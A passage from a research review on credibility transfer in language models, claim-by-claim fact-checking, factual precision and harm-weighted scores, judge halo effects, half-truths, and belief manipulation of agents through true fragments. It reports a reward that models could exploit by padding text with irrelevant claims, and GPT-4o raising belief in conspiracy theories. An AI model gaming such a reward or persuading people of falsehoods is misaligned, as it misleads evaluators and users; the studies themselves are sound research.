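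An experiment with invented arithmetic comes closer to testing a track record. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and several named agents wrote equations. One agent, G, nearly always used the true meaning of three operators, and the training data contained no equations in which G used the fourth. When the data included other agents who were truthful about every operator, the model predicted that G would use the true meaning of the fourth. When the other agents were each truthful about different operators, it predicted that G would use the false meaning, because the agent most like G used it.

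The model thus applied a source's record to a new subject when reliability was a general trait of sources in its training data. This may partly explain why models differed in how they treated Guan's river forecasters, since how far a model generalizes a source's competence could depend on how often competence in one subject goes with competence in others in its training text. No one has tested that connection.

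The arithmetic model had already learned both meanings of the fourth operator from other agents. Classifiers could read both the true and the false result from its internal state before it answered. What it had learned about G only determined which result it used. As in the toy network, this mechanism selects among answers the model has already learned, but a model reading the discharge note has learned neither answer about the blood thinner.

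Personas would also explain how a note's clinical style could create trust by itself, if formal medical prose marks the truthful persona. Ravfogel and colleagues removed style from their data to show that a truth signal can form without it. Real text contains both style and truth signals, and training would do little to make a model separate the two.

### Learning which source to learn from

One experiment does involve claims for which the model has no stored answer. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, invented aliases for famous people, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias began with one of two random strings, called tags, which represented sources. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag agreed with the questions and answers about the alias,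 while those with the other tag contradicted them.

In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers to confirm them. It later answered questions about these aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but the tags had no meaning beyond their track record, so that record must have caused it. Across model sizes, the effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

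Whether the model came to trust the reliable tag more is less certain. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked it directly for the name behind an alias, it did better with definitions carrying a new tag than with those carrying the reliable one. They could not explain this. On that question, at least, the gap between the two original tags seems to come more from lost trust in the unreliable tag than from added trust in the reliable one.

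The experiment also concerns what a model learns during training. A physician's model reads the discharge note without being trained on it, and may treat sources differently in that case.

### Agreement matters more than credentials

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that models learn more from reputable-looking sources. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that presented a false fact as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They compared versions of the documents that cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. All three versions implanted the false fact equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

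In a separate comparison, removing contradictions with the false story and stating the false fact more clearly and directly also made a large difference. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less.

These results are compatible with the experiment on tags. In that experiment, one tag had repeatedly proved useful and the other had not, so telling them apart could help the model. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same false fact, whichever institution they cited, so the model had no basis for preferring one source to another. "Consistency" here also means agreement with the false story, so the results can't show that accurate statements make a nearby false one more believable. They do suggest that a model believes a falsehood more easily when nothing around it conflicts with it.

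The fact's plausibility also mattered. Models defended plausible falsehoods even when challenged, but their belief in blatant ones was fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The blood-thinner statement is plausible.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied the related case of errors that agree with each other. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong one the error generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that reproduced the frequencies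 in its training data would score 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8% of the time, or 49.3% after controlling for length, so it had no preference for the truth. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Training on one other false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, still produced a preference for the truth, and Krestnikov has no explanation for that exception.

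The title refers to the idea that a model favours truth because a single correct rule is more compact than a list of unrelated errors. Krestnikov presented experiments in support of this idea in the first version of the paper, but withdrew that interpretation in the revision because the apparent preference for truth came largely from comparing the correct solution with only one of many possible errors. Compression still motivates the work, but the experiments do not establish it as the cause.

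This matters for the truth co-occurrence hypothesis because Ravfogel and colleagues' false examples are random, the easiest kind of falsehood to recognise. Real misinformation often follows a consistent story. A model trained on such text might learn to represent which camp a text belongs to rather than whether it is true, since both would predict the next claim equally well. Krestnikov did not test whether trust spreads between statements, so this too is an inference. If it is right, the model would infer from nineteen true statements that the discharge note is ordinary medical writing, which a note containing a mistake can also be.

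### When the context has nothing to do with the claim

Zheng and colleagues found that unrelated passages made models accept more false claims about wind energy, which is hard to explain with the toy network. Without a passage, the models rejected most of these claims, so they had apparently stored the correct answer for most of them. If the passages registered as truthful, the stored answers should have grown stronger and acceptance should have fallen. Instead, acceptance rose for all nine claims, by 4 to 27 points.

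Acceptance of the matching true claims hardly changed, rising from 88.6% to 88.8%. They had less room to rise, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. By this report's own rough calculation, the odds of accepting the false claims rose about 2.5-fold, and the same increase in odds would have taken acceptance of the true claims to about 95%.

The passages might produce this pattern by making a model both more likely to accept any statement and less sure of what it knows. Both effects would raise acceptance of false claims, but they would have opposite effects on acceptance of true claims and could cancel out. The experiment doesn't identify the mechanism, and Zheng and colleagues leave it open.

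Neither effect requires any trust in the passage. Repeating the experiment with passages full of obvious errors would help separate the explanations. If acceptance of the false claims rose by just as much, the truthfulness of the original passages could not have caused the increase.

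## Splitting a text into claims, and what an average score hides

A fact-checker can try to prevent credibility transfer by taking each claim out of its document and judging it on separate evidence. The usual method is *claim decomposition*, which splits a text into claims that a person or program can check separately. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) does this for biographies written by language models. It splits each biography into short statements and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one.

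The nineteen true statements can't make the false one more believable if the checker never sees them. In practice, though, the checker needs some context to check the claim, and averaging the verdicts can hide the false claim again.

### One sentence, two verdicts

Suppose the discharge note contains the sentence "Fortunately, she had stopped it a week earlier, and she went home on 500 mg of metformin twice a day." Here "it" refers to the blood thinner mentioned in the note's previous sentence, and the part about metformin is true. A hospital pharmacist later phoned the daughter and recorded that the patient took her blood thinner on the morning she fell.

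*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a procedure that uses a language model to prepare sentences for checking in three steps: selection, disambiguation and decomposition. A fact-checking system then finds evidence and gives the verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson designed Claimify for models' answers to questions, but the same steps can apply to a note.

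| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Selection | She had stopped it a week earlier, and she went home on 500 mg of metformin twice a day |
| Disambiguation | The patient had stopped her blood thinner a week before her fall, and she went home on 500 mg of metformin twice a day |
| Decomposition | (1) The patient stopped her blood thinner a week before her fall; (2) the patient went home on 500 mg of metformin twice a day |
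| Evidence | (1) The pharmacist's record of the call; (2) the discharge prescription |
| Verdict | (1) Refuted; (2) supported |

Claimify's Selection step removes "fortunately" because no evidence could show that an opinion is true or false. It keeps the statement about the blood thinner because evidence could in principle show whether it is true, even if the physician reading the note has none. Claimify therefore counts far fewer statements as unverifiable than this report does.

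Disambiguation is more likely to lose the statement. Claimify keeps an ambiguous sentence only if readers would probably agree on what it means. If the previous sentence had mentioned both a blood thinner and a painkiller, "it" could mean either, and Claimify would discard the whole sentence, including the clear part about metformin. This stops the system from checking a claim the doctor never made, but leaves a potentially dangerous statement unchecked.

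Leaving out context can also reverse a verdict. Suppose the ward withheld the blood thinner before the operation. If the extracted claim said only that the patient stopped taking her blood thinner, a checker could find the ward's record and mark it as supported. Metropolitansky and Larson test for this by adding as much context as possible to each claim and checking whether the verdict changes. In their example, John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A checker given only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and wrongly reject the claim.

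### What 95% leaves out

*Factual precision* is the share of a text's extracted claims that the evidence supports. If a checker extracts *T* claims and finds support for *S* of them, then

*P* = *S*/*T*.

For the discharge note, *P* is 19/20, or 95%. It would also be 95% if the note's only mistake were giving the patient's age as 73 instead of 74, so a physician can't tell from the score whether it is safe to rely on the note.

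The average also discards information that the checker already has. A reader who knew only the score could reasonably be 95% confident in a statement picked at random from the note. But the checker found a record that refutes the statement about the blood thinner. Averaging turns the twenty verdicts back into a measure of the source's reliability, the kind of judgment that splitting the note into claims was supposed to replace.

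The score also depends on how finely the checker splits the text. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". Suppose a checker split the false statement about the blood thinner into three claims: that the patient had been prescribed the drug, that she stopped taking it, and that she stopped a week before the fall. Only the first is true, so the note's score would be 20/22, or 91%. If the checker instead split a true statement about the operation into six true claims, the score would be 24/25, or 96%.

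Real scoring systems can also extract different claims from the same text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only verifiable claims and checks each against ten web search results. When they ran it twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

Adding true statements raises the score without correcting anything. If the hospital added twenty true remarks about the weather and the ward's visiting hours, the note's factual precision would rise to 39/40, or 97.5%. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of the long responses they studied. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for answers to other factual requests. The researchers consider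 these drops an upper bound, because annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

Models could learn to pad their text if developers train them on such scores. One training method that Amatya and colleagues examined includes the reward *S*/(1 + *T*), which would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 if the note gained those twenty remarks. They found that the reward increased with the number of irrelevant claims, and describe this as a way for models to exploit it. However, the model trained with this reward included such claims in 36% of its biographies, no more often than the other models that wrote at length. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on this reward produced more padding.

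### When there is no evidence either way

Without the pharmacist's phone call, the hospital's records neither support nor refute the statement about the blood thinner. The note's score then depends on how the checker scores a claim it can't settle.

| Treatment of the unsettled claim | Score for the note |
|---|---|
| Leave it out of the calculation | 19/19, or 100% |
| Count it as unsupported | 19/20, or 95% |
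| Report it separately | 95% supported, 0% refuted, 5% unsettled |

A reader who sees a score of 100% has no sign that the most important statement went unchecked. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how large this effect can be. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopaedia articles from memory, then checked claims from a random sample against Wikipedia. They sorted the claims into supported (*n*ₛ), refuted (*n*ᵣ) and insufficient evidence (*n*ᵤ), and calculated

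precision = *n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ᵣ) and true rate = *n*ₛ/(*n*ₛ + *n*ᵣ + *n*ᵤ).

For subjects that Wikipedia covers, precision was 97.1%, but the true rate was only 68.4%. Another 1.2% of the claims were false according to Wikipedia, and 30.5% could not be settled from it. The gap widened as the model followed links away from its starting article. From one link away to six, the true rate fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while precision fell only from 97.9% to 96.5%.

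Saeed and Razniewski's figures don't establish their conclusion that the model asserts no more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that its true claims about them just can't be verified on Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles rarely include statements that something didn't happen, so a detail the model invented would usually end up in the same category as a true but obscure one. The share of true claims could be anywhere from 68% to almost 99%.

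A checker with a separate category for unsettled claims still has to recognise when it lacks evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the relevant evidence for 300 claims and leaving only passages about other claims. Their systems, built from open-weight models, still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because models can learn facts about public events in training, but a definite verdict on the blood thinner would be a guess.

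A more cautious model can also get fewer claims right. When the relevant evidence was present, a 27-billion-parameter model declined to decide far more often than a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model gave the right verdict on 156 claims, and the smaller one on 186.

Counting unsettled claims as failures causes the opposite problem, because a true claim without retrieved evidence gets the same label as a false one. In Amatya and colleagues' paper, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. They judged the other 35% to be supported.

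If VeriScore marks 62% of claims as supported and these error rates apply, this report's rough estimate of the real share is 0.62 × 0.97 + 0.38 × 0.35, or about 73%. The estimate is uncertain because it ignores claims on which the two researchers disagreed, which are probably harder to judge. Still, anyone who used these labels as a source's track record would treat many of its true claims as mistakes.

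### All or nothing, or weighted by harm

One way to stop true claims from hiding a false one is to fail the whole text if any claim in it is false. This is logically correct, since "every statement in this note is true" is false if one statement is false. But it is not much use for comparing long documents. As calculated earlier, 64% of twenty-statement notes by a careful author would fail, most of them because of only one or two mistakes.

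Studies of medical chatbots often apply an even stricter rule, under which a response fails if it contains anything *unsupported*. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) examined the effects of this rule by asking five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained something invented, such as a type of brace that doesn't exist. Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) failed, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that Allaf and Ozcan judged could change a patient's treatment. The most common problem was a citation they could not verify. In 78 responses, the only fault was a citation whose database lookup did not complete, which isn't evidence that the model made a mistake.

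The stricter rule also exaggerated the differences between models. Their failure rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of clinically important errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. The study was too small to rule out real differences in safety, and the researchers defined the severity categories themselves. When they tried six definitions of a clinically important error, the overall failure rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the rate of important errors.

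These figures also do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Clinically important errors appeared in 1.8% of responses to the 55 questions that contained nothing invented, and in 26.7% of responses to the other questions.

Instead of sorting whole responses by severity, a checker can weight each claim by the harm it could do. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, developed such a score for answers to veterinary questions. A language model rates each claim from 1, for no clinical consequence, to 5, for direct harm to the patient if the claim is wrong and someone acts on it. It gives this rating without considering whether the claim is correct. Another step checks whether the passages cited in the answer support the claim. If *w*ᵢ is the harm rating of claim *i*, and *v*ᵢ is 1 when the passages support it and 0 when they don't, the total unsupported harm is

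*H* = Σ *w*ᵢᵖ(1 − *v*ᵢ), with *p* = 2.426.

The supported share of the total potential harm is 1 − *H* / Σ *w*ᵢᵖ. Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent *p* so that claims rated 5 would carry half of the total weight if all five ratings were equally common.

The next table applies these scores to the discharge note, in an example made up for this report. The blood-thinner statement has a harm rating of 5. Of the other nineteen statements, five are rated 4, four are rated 3, four are rated 2 and six are rated 1.

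| Score | Blood-thinner claim fails | A claim rated 1 fails | Blood-thinner claim fails, with 20 true claims rated 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 95% | 95% | 97.5% |
| All or nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Supported share of potential harm | 82.2% | 99.6% | 83.4% |
| Total unsupported harm | 49.6 | 1.0 | 49.6 |

Only the last two scores distinguish a dangerous error from a trivial one. Padding the note still improves the share slightly, but it doesn't change the total. But long documents accumulate higher totals, so the total is a poor way to compare a one-page note with a textbook.

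To test the method, Kartáč and colleagues had three veterinary experts or students rate each of almost 5,000 claims. Weighting by harm improved the total's rank correlation with scores calculated from these ratings, from 0.666 to 0.740 with Gemini 3.6 Flash. It slightly reduced the share's correlation, from 0.770 to 0.760. The raters never scored whole passages, so the test can't show whether either score matches their overall judgment of how dangerous a passage is. They also agreed less about harm (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether the passages supported a claim (0.62).

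Because the harm rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, it may be most useful for claims nobody has checked. A system could show the physician that the statement about the blood thinner is potentially dangerous and has no supporting evidence. That would be more helpful than any of the scores in the table, because with those the physician still has to find the statement.

### When splitting improves the verdict

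Splitting a text into claims creates the problem of how to combine the verdicts, and it can also make the verdicts themselves worse. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split into 1,169 parts. Human annotators judged each part and marked the sentences of news coverage that supported their judgment. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then classified each whole rumour as true or false.

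They measured performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the model's verdicts of each kind that were right with the share of rumours of that kind that it found, and gives true and false rumours equal weight. They also used two other collections, MMM-Fact and COVID-Fact, for which they had no judgments or evidence for separate parts.

| Collection | What the model received | F1 | Change from whole claim |
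|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter rumours | Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 | – |
| Twitter rumours | Parts with correct verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 | +0.023 |
| Twitter rumours | Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 | +0.063 |
| Twitter rumours | Parts with their own evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 | −0.016 |
| MMM-Fact | Parts with no verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.688 | −0.067 |
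| COVID-Fact | Parts with no verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.725 | −0.011 |

The gain of 0.063 appeared only when the model had both the right evidence for each part of the rumour and the annotators' verdicts on those parts. The verdicts make the test much easier, because knowing which parts are true is most of what is needed to judge the whole rumour. With the evidence alone, the model did slightly worse than when it judged the rumour whole.

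The loss on MMM-Fact was about as large as that gain. Akhter and colleagues attribute the loss to noise from parts without matching evidence. The length of the prompt could also have contributed, since each claim came with six to ten sources and the prompt repeated them all after every part.

When the model received Qwen's predicted verdicts instead of the annotators', it scored 0.596 if each part had its own evidence and 0.434 if the evidence was repeated. Matching the evidence to the parts therefore made a large difference once the verdicts contained mistakes. Replacing Qwen's verdicts with those of a more cautious system changed the scores to 0.584 and 0.442, differences well within the variation between runs. These results give little support to Akhter and colleagues' argument that a cautious checker, which often leaves a part undecided, does less damage than one that commits to wrong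 verdicts.

A correct verdict can also rest on evidence that doesn't justify it. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) gives an example in which a system correctly marks a claim as supported but cites a passage with a different date. In the discharge note, a checker could mark the metformin dose as supported because it found a prescription for metformin, even though the prescription was for a different dose. The dose in the note happens to be right, so an accuracy test would count the verdict as correct.

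Dey and Collomosse measure the problem by having a second model judge whether the cited text implies the claim. On a collection of claims with retrieved evidence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time, but the second model judged that the cited text justified only 29.7% of Llama's "supported" verdicts. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because in a separate test on evidence selected by people, the second model missed about a fifth of the passages that supported the claim.

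They also tested whether how a claim is split matters. One method forced each claim into a form with slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. On short claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking collection, this cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Rechecking the extracted evidence against the full claim raised accuracy to 78.7%. Splitting each claim into as many or as few statements as it needed gave 93.3%, better than not splitting.

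These results suggest that the rigid form caused most of the problems. A short claim may have no "why" or "where", and "a week before" is hard to check separately from the event it dates. Even when a text is split well, the checker must decide whether the parts belong together, because every part can have support while the whole is misleading.

### A checker with an overall impression

Splitting a note into claims doesn't guarantee that each one is judged independently. If a checker sees all twenty statements in one prompt and rates the first nineteen as accurate, it could be more likely to accept the twentieth. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, in which an overall impression influences ratings that should be independent.

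*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) looked for a halo effect in twelve language models that graded student essays. Some were practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which marks five skills separately. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the correlation that the writers' ability would explain. The remaining correlation between a model's marks averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

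Asking for each mark in a separate request reduced the halo effect. Across six of the cheaper models, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six had a lower correlation than before. Some of the effect may have remained because the model still read the whole essay each time.

The models did not clearly show more halo than people. An initial comparison suggested they might, but it used different essays and marking criteria for the models and the trained human graders. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and criteria, no model showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human graders. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the size of the effect changed so much with the method of calculation.

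Essay marks are only indirect evidence about factual claims, because how well an argument is organised is a matter of degree and a grader can't check it against anything outside the essay. A prescription either gives a dose of 500 mg or it doesn't, so a general impression is less likely to affect the judgment. The halo effect seems more likely to matter for a claim like the one about the blood thinner, where the evidence is thin and the checker has to decide whether it is good enough.

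Kartáč and colleagues' system could be vulnerable to credibility transfer because it checks all the claims from a passage in a single request. A run of supported claims might make the model more willing to accept the next one, which is the effect the tool is meant to prevent. A simple test would be to check the same claim once by itself and once alongside nineteen supported ones, with the same evidence both times. Sunkavalli's result gives some reason to expect a difference, and also suggests that separate requests would reduce it.

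### Checking the source that checkers trust

FActScore treats a claim as supported if Wikipedia supports it, so its judgments are only as reliable as Wikipedia. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split 1,485 Wikipedia biographies into claims. They compared claims in each article's introduction with the rest of the article, and claims in the rest of the article with their cited sources, if those were freely available online.

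In the analysed part of the data, the rest of the article did not support 19.3% of the claims in the introductions, and the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the main text. Few introductory claims could be traced to an outside source, because for 82% of them the main-text sentences that should have provided the link had no citation of their own.

These percentages are not error rates. Many of the unsupported claims in introductions were dates and places of birth or death that the rest of the article didn't repeat. Many claims in the main text came from books or paywalled articles, which Walden and colleagues could not check. Some of the labels are probably wrong too, since GPT-4o mini assigned them, and it agreed with human annotators only moderately, about as well as they agreed with one another. Evidence was also much harder to find when it was spread over two or three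 sentences, so an automated checker could miss it.

The evidence shows only that a reader with an internet connection can't confirm about a quarter of Wikipedia's claims from the sources cited. It doesn't justify counting all of those claims as false, or accepting them all because of Wikipedia's reputation, since some may be false.

The choice of reference can affect a text's score more than the text itself does. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, factual precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the models changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of that difference could come from unreliable web pages, and some from true details that Wikipedia leaves out.

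Claim decomposition therefore still relies on trusting a source, but that source is now the reference rather than the document being checked. This helps when the reference is more reliable or its author had better access to the facts. The pharmacist's record refutes the statement about the blood thinner only if the pharmacist heard the daughter correctly, and the original mistake arose because a doctor misheard her.

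## True statements that add up to a false conclusion

Credibility transfer could not mislead a model that judged each statement on its own evidence, regardless of who wrote it. But the model could still read a note containing only true statements and wrongly conclude that the patient had stopped taking her blood thinner.

Imagine that the doctor replaces the false sentence in the discharge note with three others:

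- She told her daughter in the spring that she disliked taking her blood thinner.
- The bag of medicines that came with her contained no blood thinner.
- A routine clotting test on admission was normal.

All three statements are accurate, so the note's factual precision rises from 95% to 100%. But a physician who reads them will probably conclude that she had stopped taking the drug. The note leaves out that the ambulance crew forgot the box on her kitchen table and that her particular drug barely affects that test.

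An *omission* leaves out a fact that would change what the reader concludes. *Misleading selection* is a choice of true facts that leads the reader to a false conclusion. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a *half-truth* as an accurate claim that omits evidence which would significantly change how plausible its implied message is. This definition covers careless omissions as well as deliberate ones. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) counts a statement as a half-truth only if the speaker omits the details on purpose.

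The pharmacist's record refutes the conclusion that she stopped, so claim-by-claim checking can catch the error if someone first writes that conclusion down as a claim. A checker that only splits the note into claims will miss it, because the conclusion isn't stated in the note.

### True fragments of six news events

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether models accept a conclusion when every fragment of information they receive is true but the fragments together don't establish it. They separate whether each fragment is true, whether the fragments together establish the conclusion, and whether the model accepts it.

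For example, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although none of the posts gave the order of the deaths.

The experiment used 1,090 rumours about six events that people had discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, a model read a set of posts containing only true information and interpreted them. It then read the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. Each model did this five times per rumour.

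| Proprietary model | Rumours accepted (%) | Open-weight model | Rumours accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7 | Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | Qwen2.5 3B | 55.4 |
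| GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4 | | |
| Average | 74.4 | Average | 70.3 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the fewest rumours. Current models may do better. Step-by-step reasoning raised acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours by 3 and 7 points in the two small models tested with it.

Taking a majority vote or adding a reviewer didn't help much either. When the majority of a model's five runs decided the verdict, acceptance was still 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the group of models. When another model reviewed the posts along with all five reports, acceptance was 57.7% to 69.5%. All five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

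Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was not always a factual error. A model might also have already believed a rumour, or agreed with it because the question suggested it. But a habit of agreeing can't explain most of the result, because acceptance was only 26.8% when a simpler procedure was used to compose the posts about Charlie Hebdo, compared with 77.0% for the full procedure.

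Every post was true in every version of the experiment, so Hu and colleagues could not measure whether that truth made the conclusion more believable. The models might have connected false posts into the same story just as readily, so the experiment does not show credibility transfer.

A further test suggests that the story itself mattered. In six open-weight models, removing the most persuasive post reversed acceptance of the false conclusion for 15.5% of the sets of posts, compared with 4.8% when another post was removed at random. Adding the persuasive post to ordinary reports about the same event had no consistent effect on belief. Its influence therefore depended on the posts around it, even though the ordinary reports gave the model at least as much reason to trust the source.

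### A monitor that checks one post at a time

Models should sometimes accept a conclusion that no single statement contains. In an artificial world where the researchers knew every fact, three small models accepted 96% to 100% of the conclusions that the evidence established. It is difficult to preserve this ability while stopping models from accepting conclusions that the evidence does not establish.

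Hu and colleagues propose a monitor that warns a model before it decides. Suppose several posts describe delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers. The posts make it plausible that the airport has closed, but none establishes it, whereas an official closure notice would. The monitor uses GPT-4.1 mini to classify each post, and raises an alarm if the posts strongly suggest a conclusion that no single post would establish.

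The alarm went off for 91.1% of the sets of posts composed around a rumour and for 4.4% of the sets of ordinary reports in chronological order. This was an easy comparison, because the ordinary reports hardly promoted the rumour. They averaged 0.09 for promotion on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.90 for the composed posts.

Hu and colleagues also composed posts around 80 true claims, using the same procedure as for the rumours. On this harder test, the monitor found direct support for only 38.8% of the claims, so it could raise a false alarm for as many as 61% of them. This is partly because it checks each post separately. Two altitude readings may together show that a plane descended rapidly, but neither shows it alone. Like claim-by-claim checking, the monitor can't detect when several statements jointly justify a conclusion.

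With the monitor, four open-weight models made the right decision 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more often, but they could also now answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for every rumour and wrong for every true control. Since the test had 158 rumours and 80 true controls, a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% when fictional names replaced the real ones, and lower with the real names. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from accepting fewer claims, whether true or false.

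### Looking for what a claim leaves out

Other researchers start with a stated claim and look for the missing context. Singamsetty and colleagues trained a small language model to sort about 12,800 statements from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, into true, half-true and false. Its macro F1, the measure that Akhter and colleagues used for Twitter rumours, was 82 out of 100. But its input included one or two sentences from the fact-checkers' explanation of their verdict, so it only had to recognise an omission that a person had already found.

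Tang, Wang and Tung withheld that explanation and supplied only the fact-checkers' evidence. Their system, TRACER, separates the evidence that a claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out. It then infers what the speaker wants people to conclude, and tests whether that conclusion would still hold if one of its assumptions were false. One claim was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". Bills had risen, but the claim implied that Obama's policies were to blame and left out that rates had risen faster under Bush.

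Adding TRACER to HiSS, a method that splits a claim into parts and checks each one, raised the share of half-true claims it found from 37.9% to 66.8%. This is fairly direct evidence that checking the parts misses omissions. A method that reasoned about the whole claim also missed 36% of the half-true claims, so splitting was not the only problem. Even with TRACER, about 45% of the claims that HiSS labelled half-true belonged in another category.

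TRACER's F1 for half-true claims was 60.5, but this does not mean it is worse than the 2023 model, because it had less help and the categories were different. Singamsetty and colleagues counted PolitiFact's "mostly true" rating as true, while Tang, Wang and Tung counted it as half-true.

A system in ordinary use also has to find its own evidence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, gave their system, RADAR, the 20 passages a search ranked most relevant. One model makes the best case for the claim, another looks for missing context, and a third gives the verdict. With GPT-4o mini in all three roles, F1 for half-true claims was 56.5, compared with 61.1 when RADAR received the fact-checkers' full evidence. Without the debate, F1 was 41.5.

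In one case, RADAR examined the claim that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children. The auction took place in 2012, so people who saw the claim after Russia's 2022 invasion could easily mistake it for a response to the war. RADAR labeled the claim half-true, while a single model labeled it true.

The critic can also turn a correct "true" into "half-true" by finding minor faults in claims that are complete enough. On a second collection of real claims, RADAR's F1 for the category covering conflicting or cherry-picked evidence was only 23.8. Looking for omissions is therefore still unreliable, at least with the small models in these experiments.

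All these systems need the missing fact to be somewhere in their evidence. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news article with material about its context, and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a system write out the missing fact before judging the article. Neither approach would help much if nobody had written down that the box was on the kitchen table. Dey and Collomosse also describe a separate kind of failure, in which evidence stops supporting a claim once its context is restored, and their method of rechecking evidence does not solve it.

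### Arguing for a conspiracy theory accurately

Mostly accurate statements can also lead people to believe something false, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it. When GPT-4o could lie, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 11.9 points on a 0–100 scale.

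In another experiment with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. GPT-4o now raised belief by 4.55 points (95% interval 2.51 to 6.58) when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 10.98 when it argued against it. The requirement made GPT-4o much less persuasive when promoting a theory but hardly affected its debunking.

GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory at all in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. The other conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. By this rough calculation, a little under half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.55 came from the model's failure to argue for the theory, and the rest from weaker persuasion when it did.

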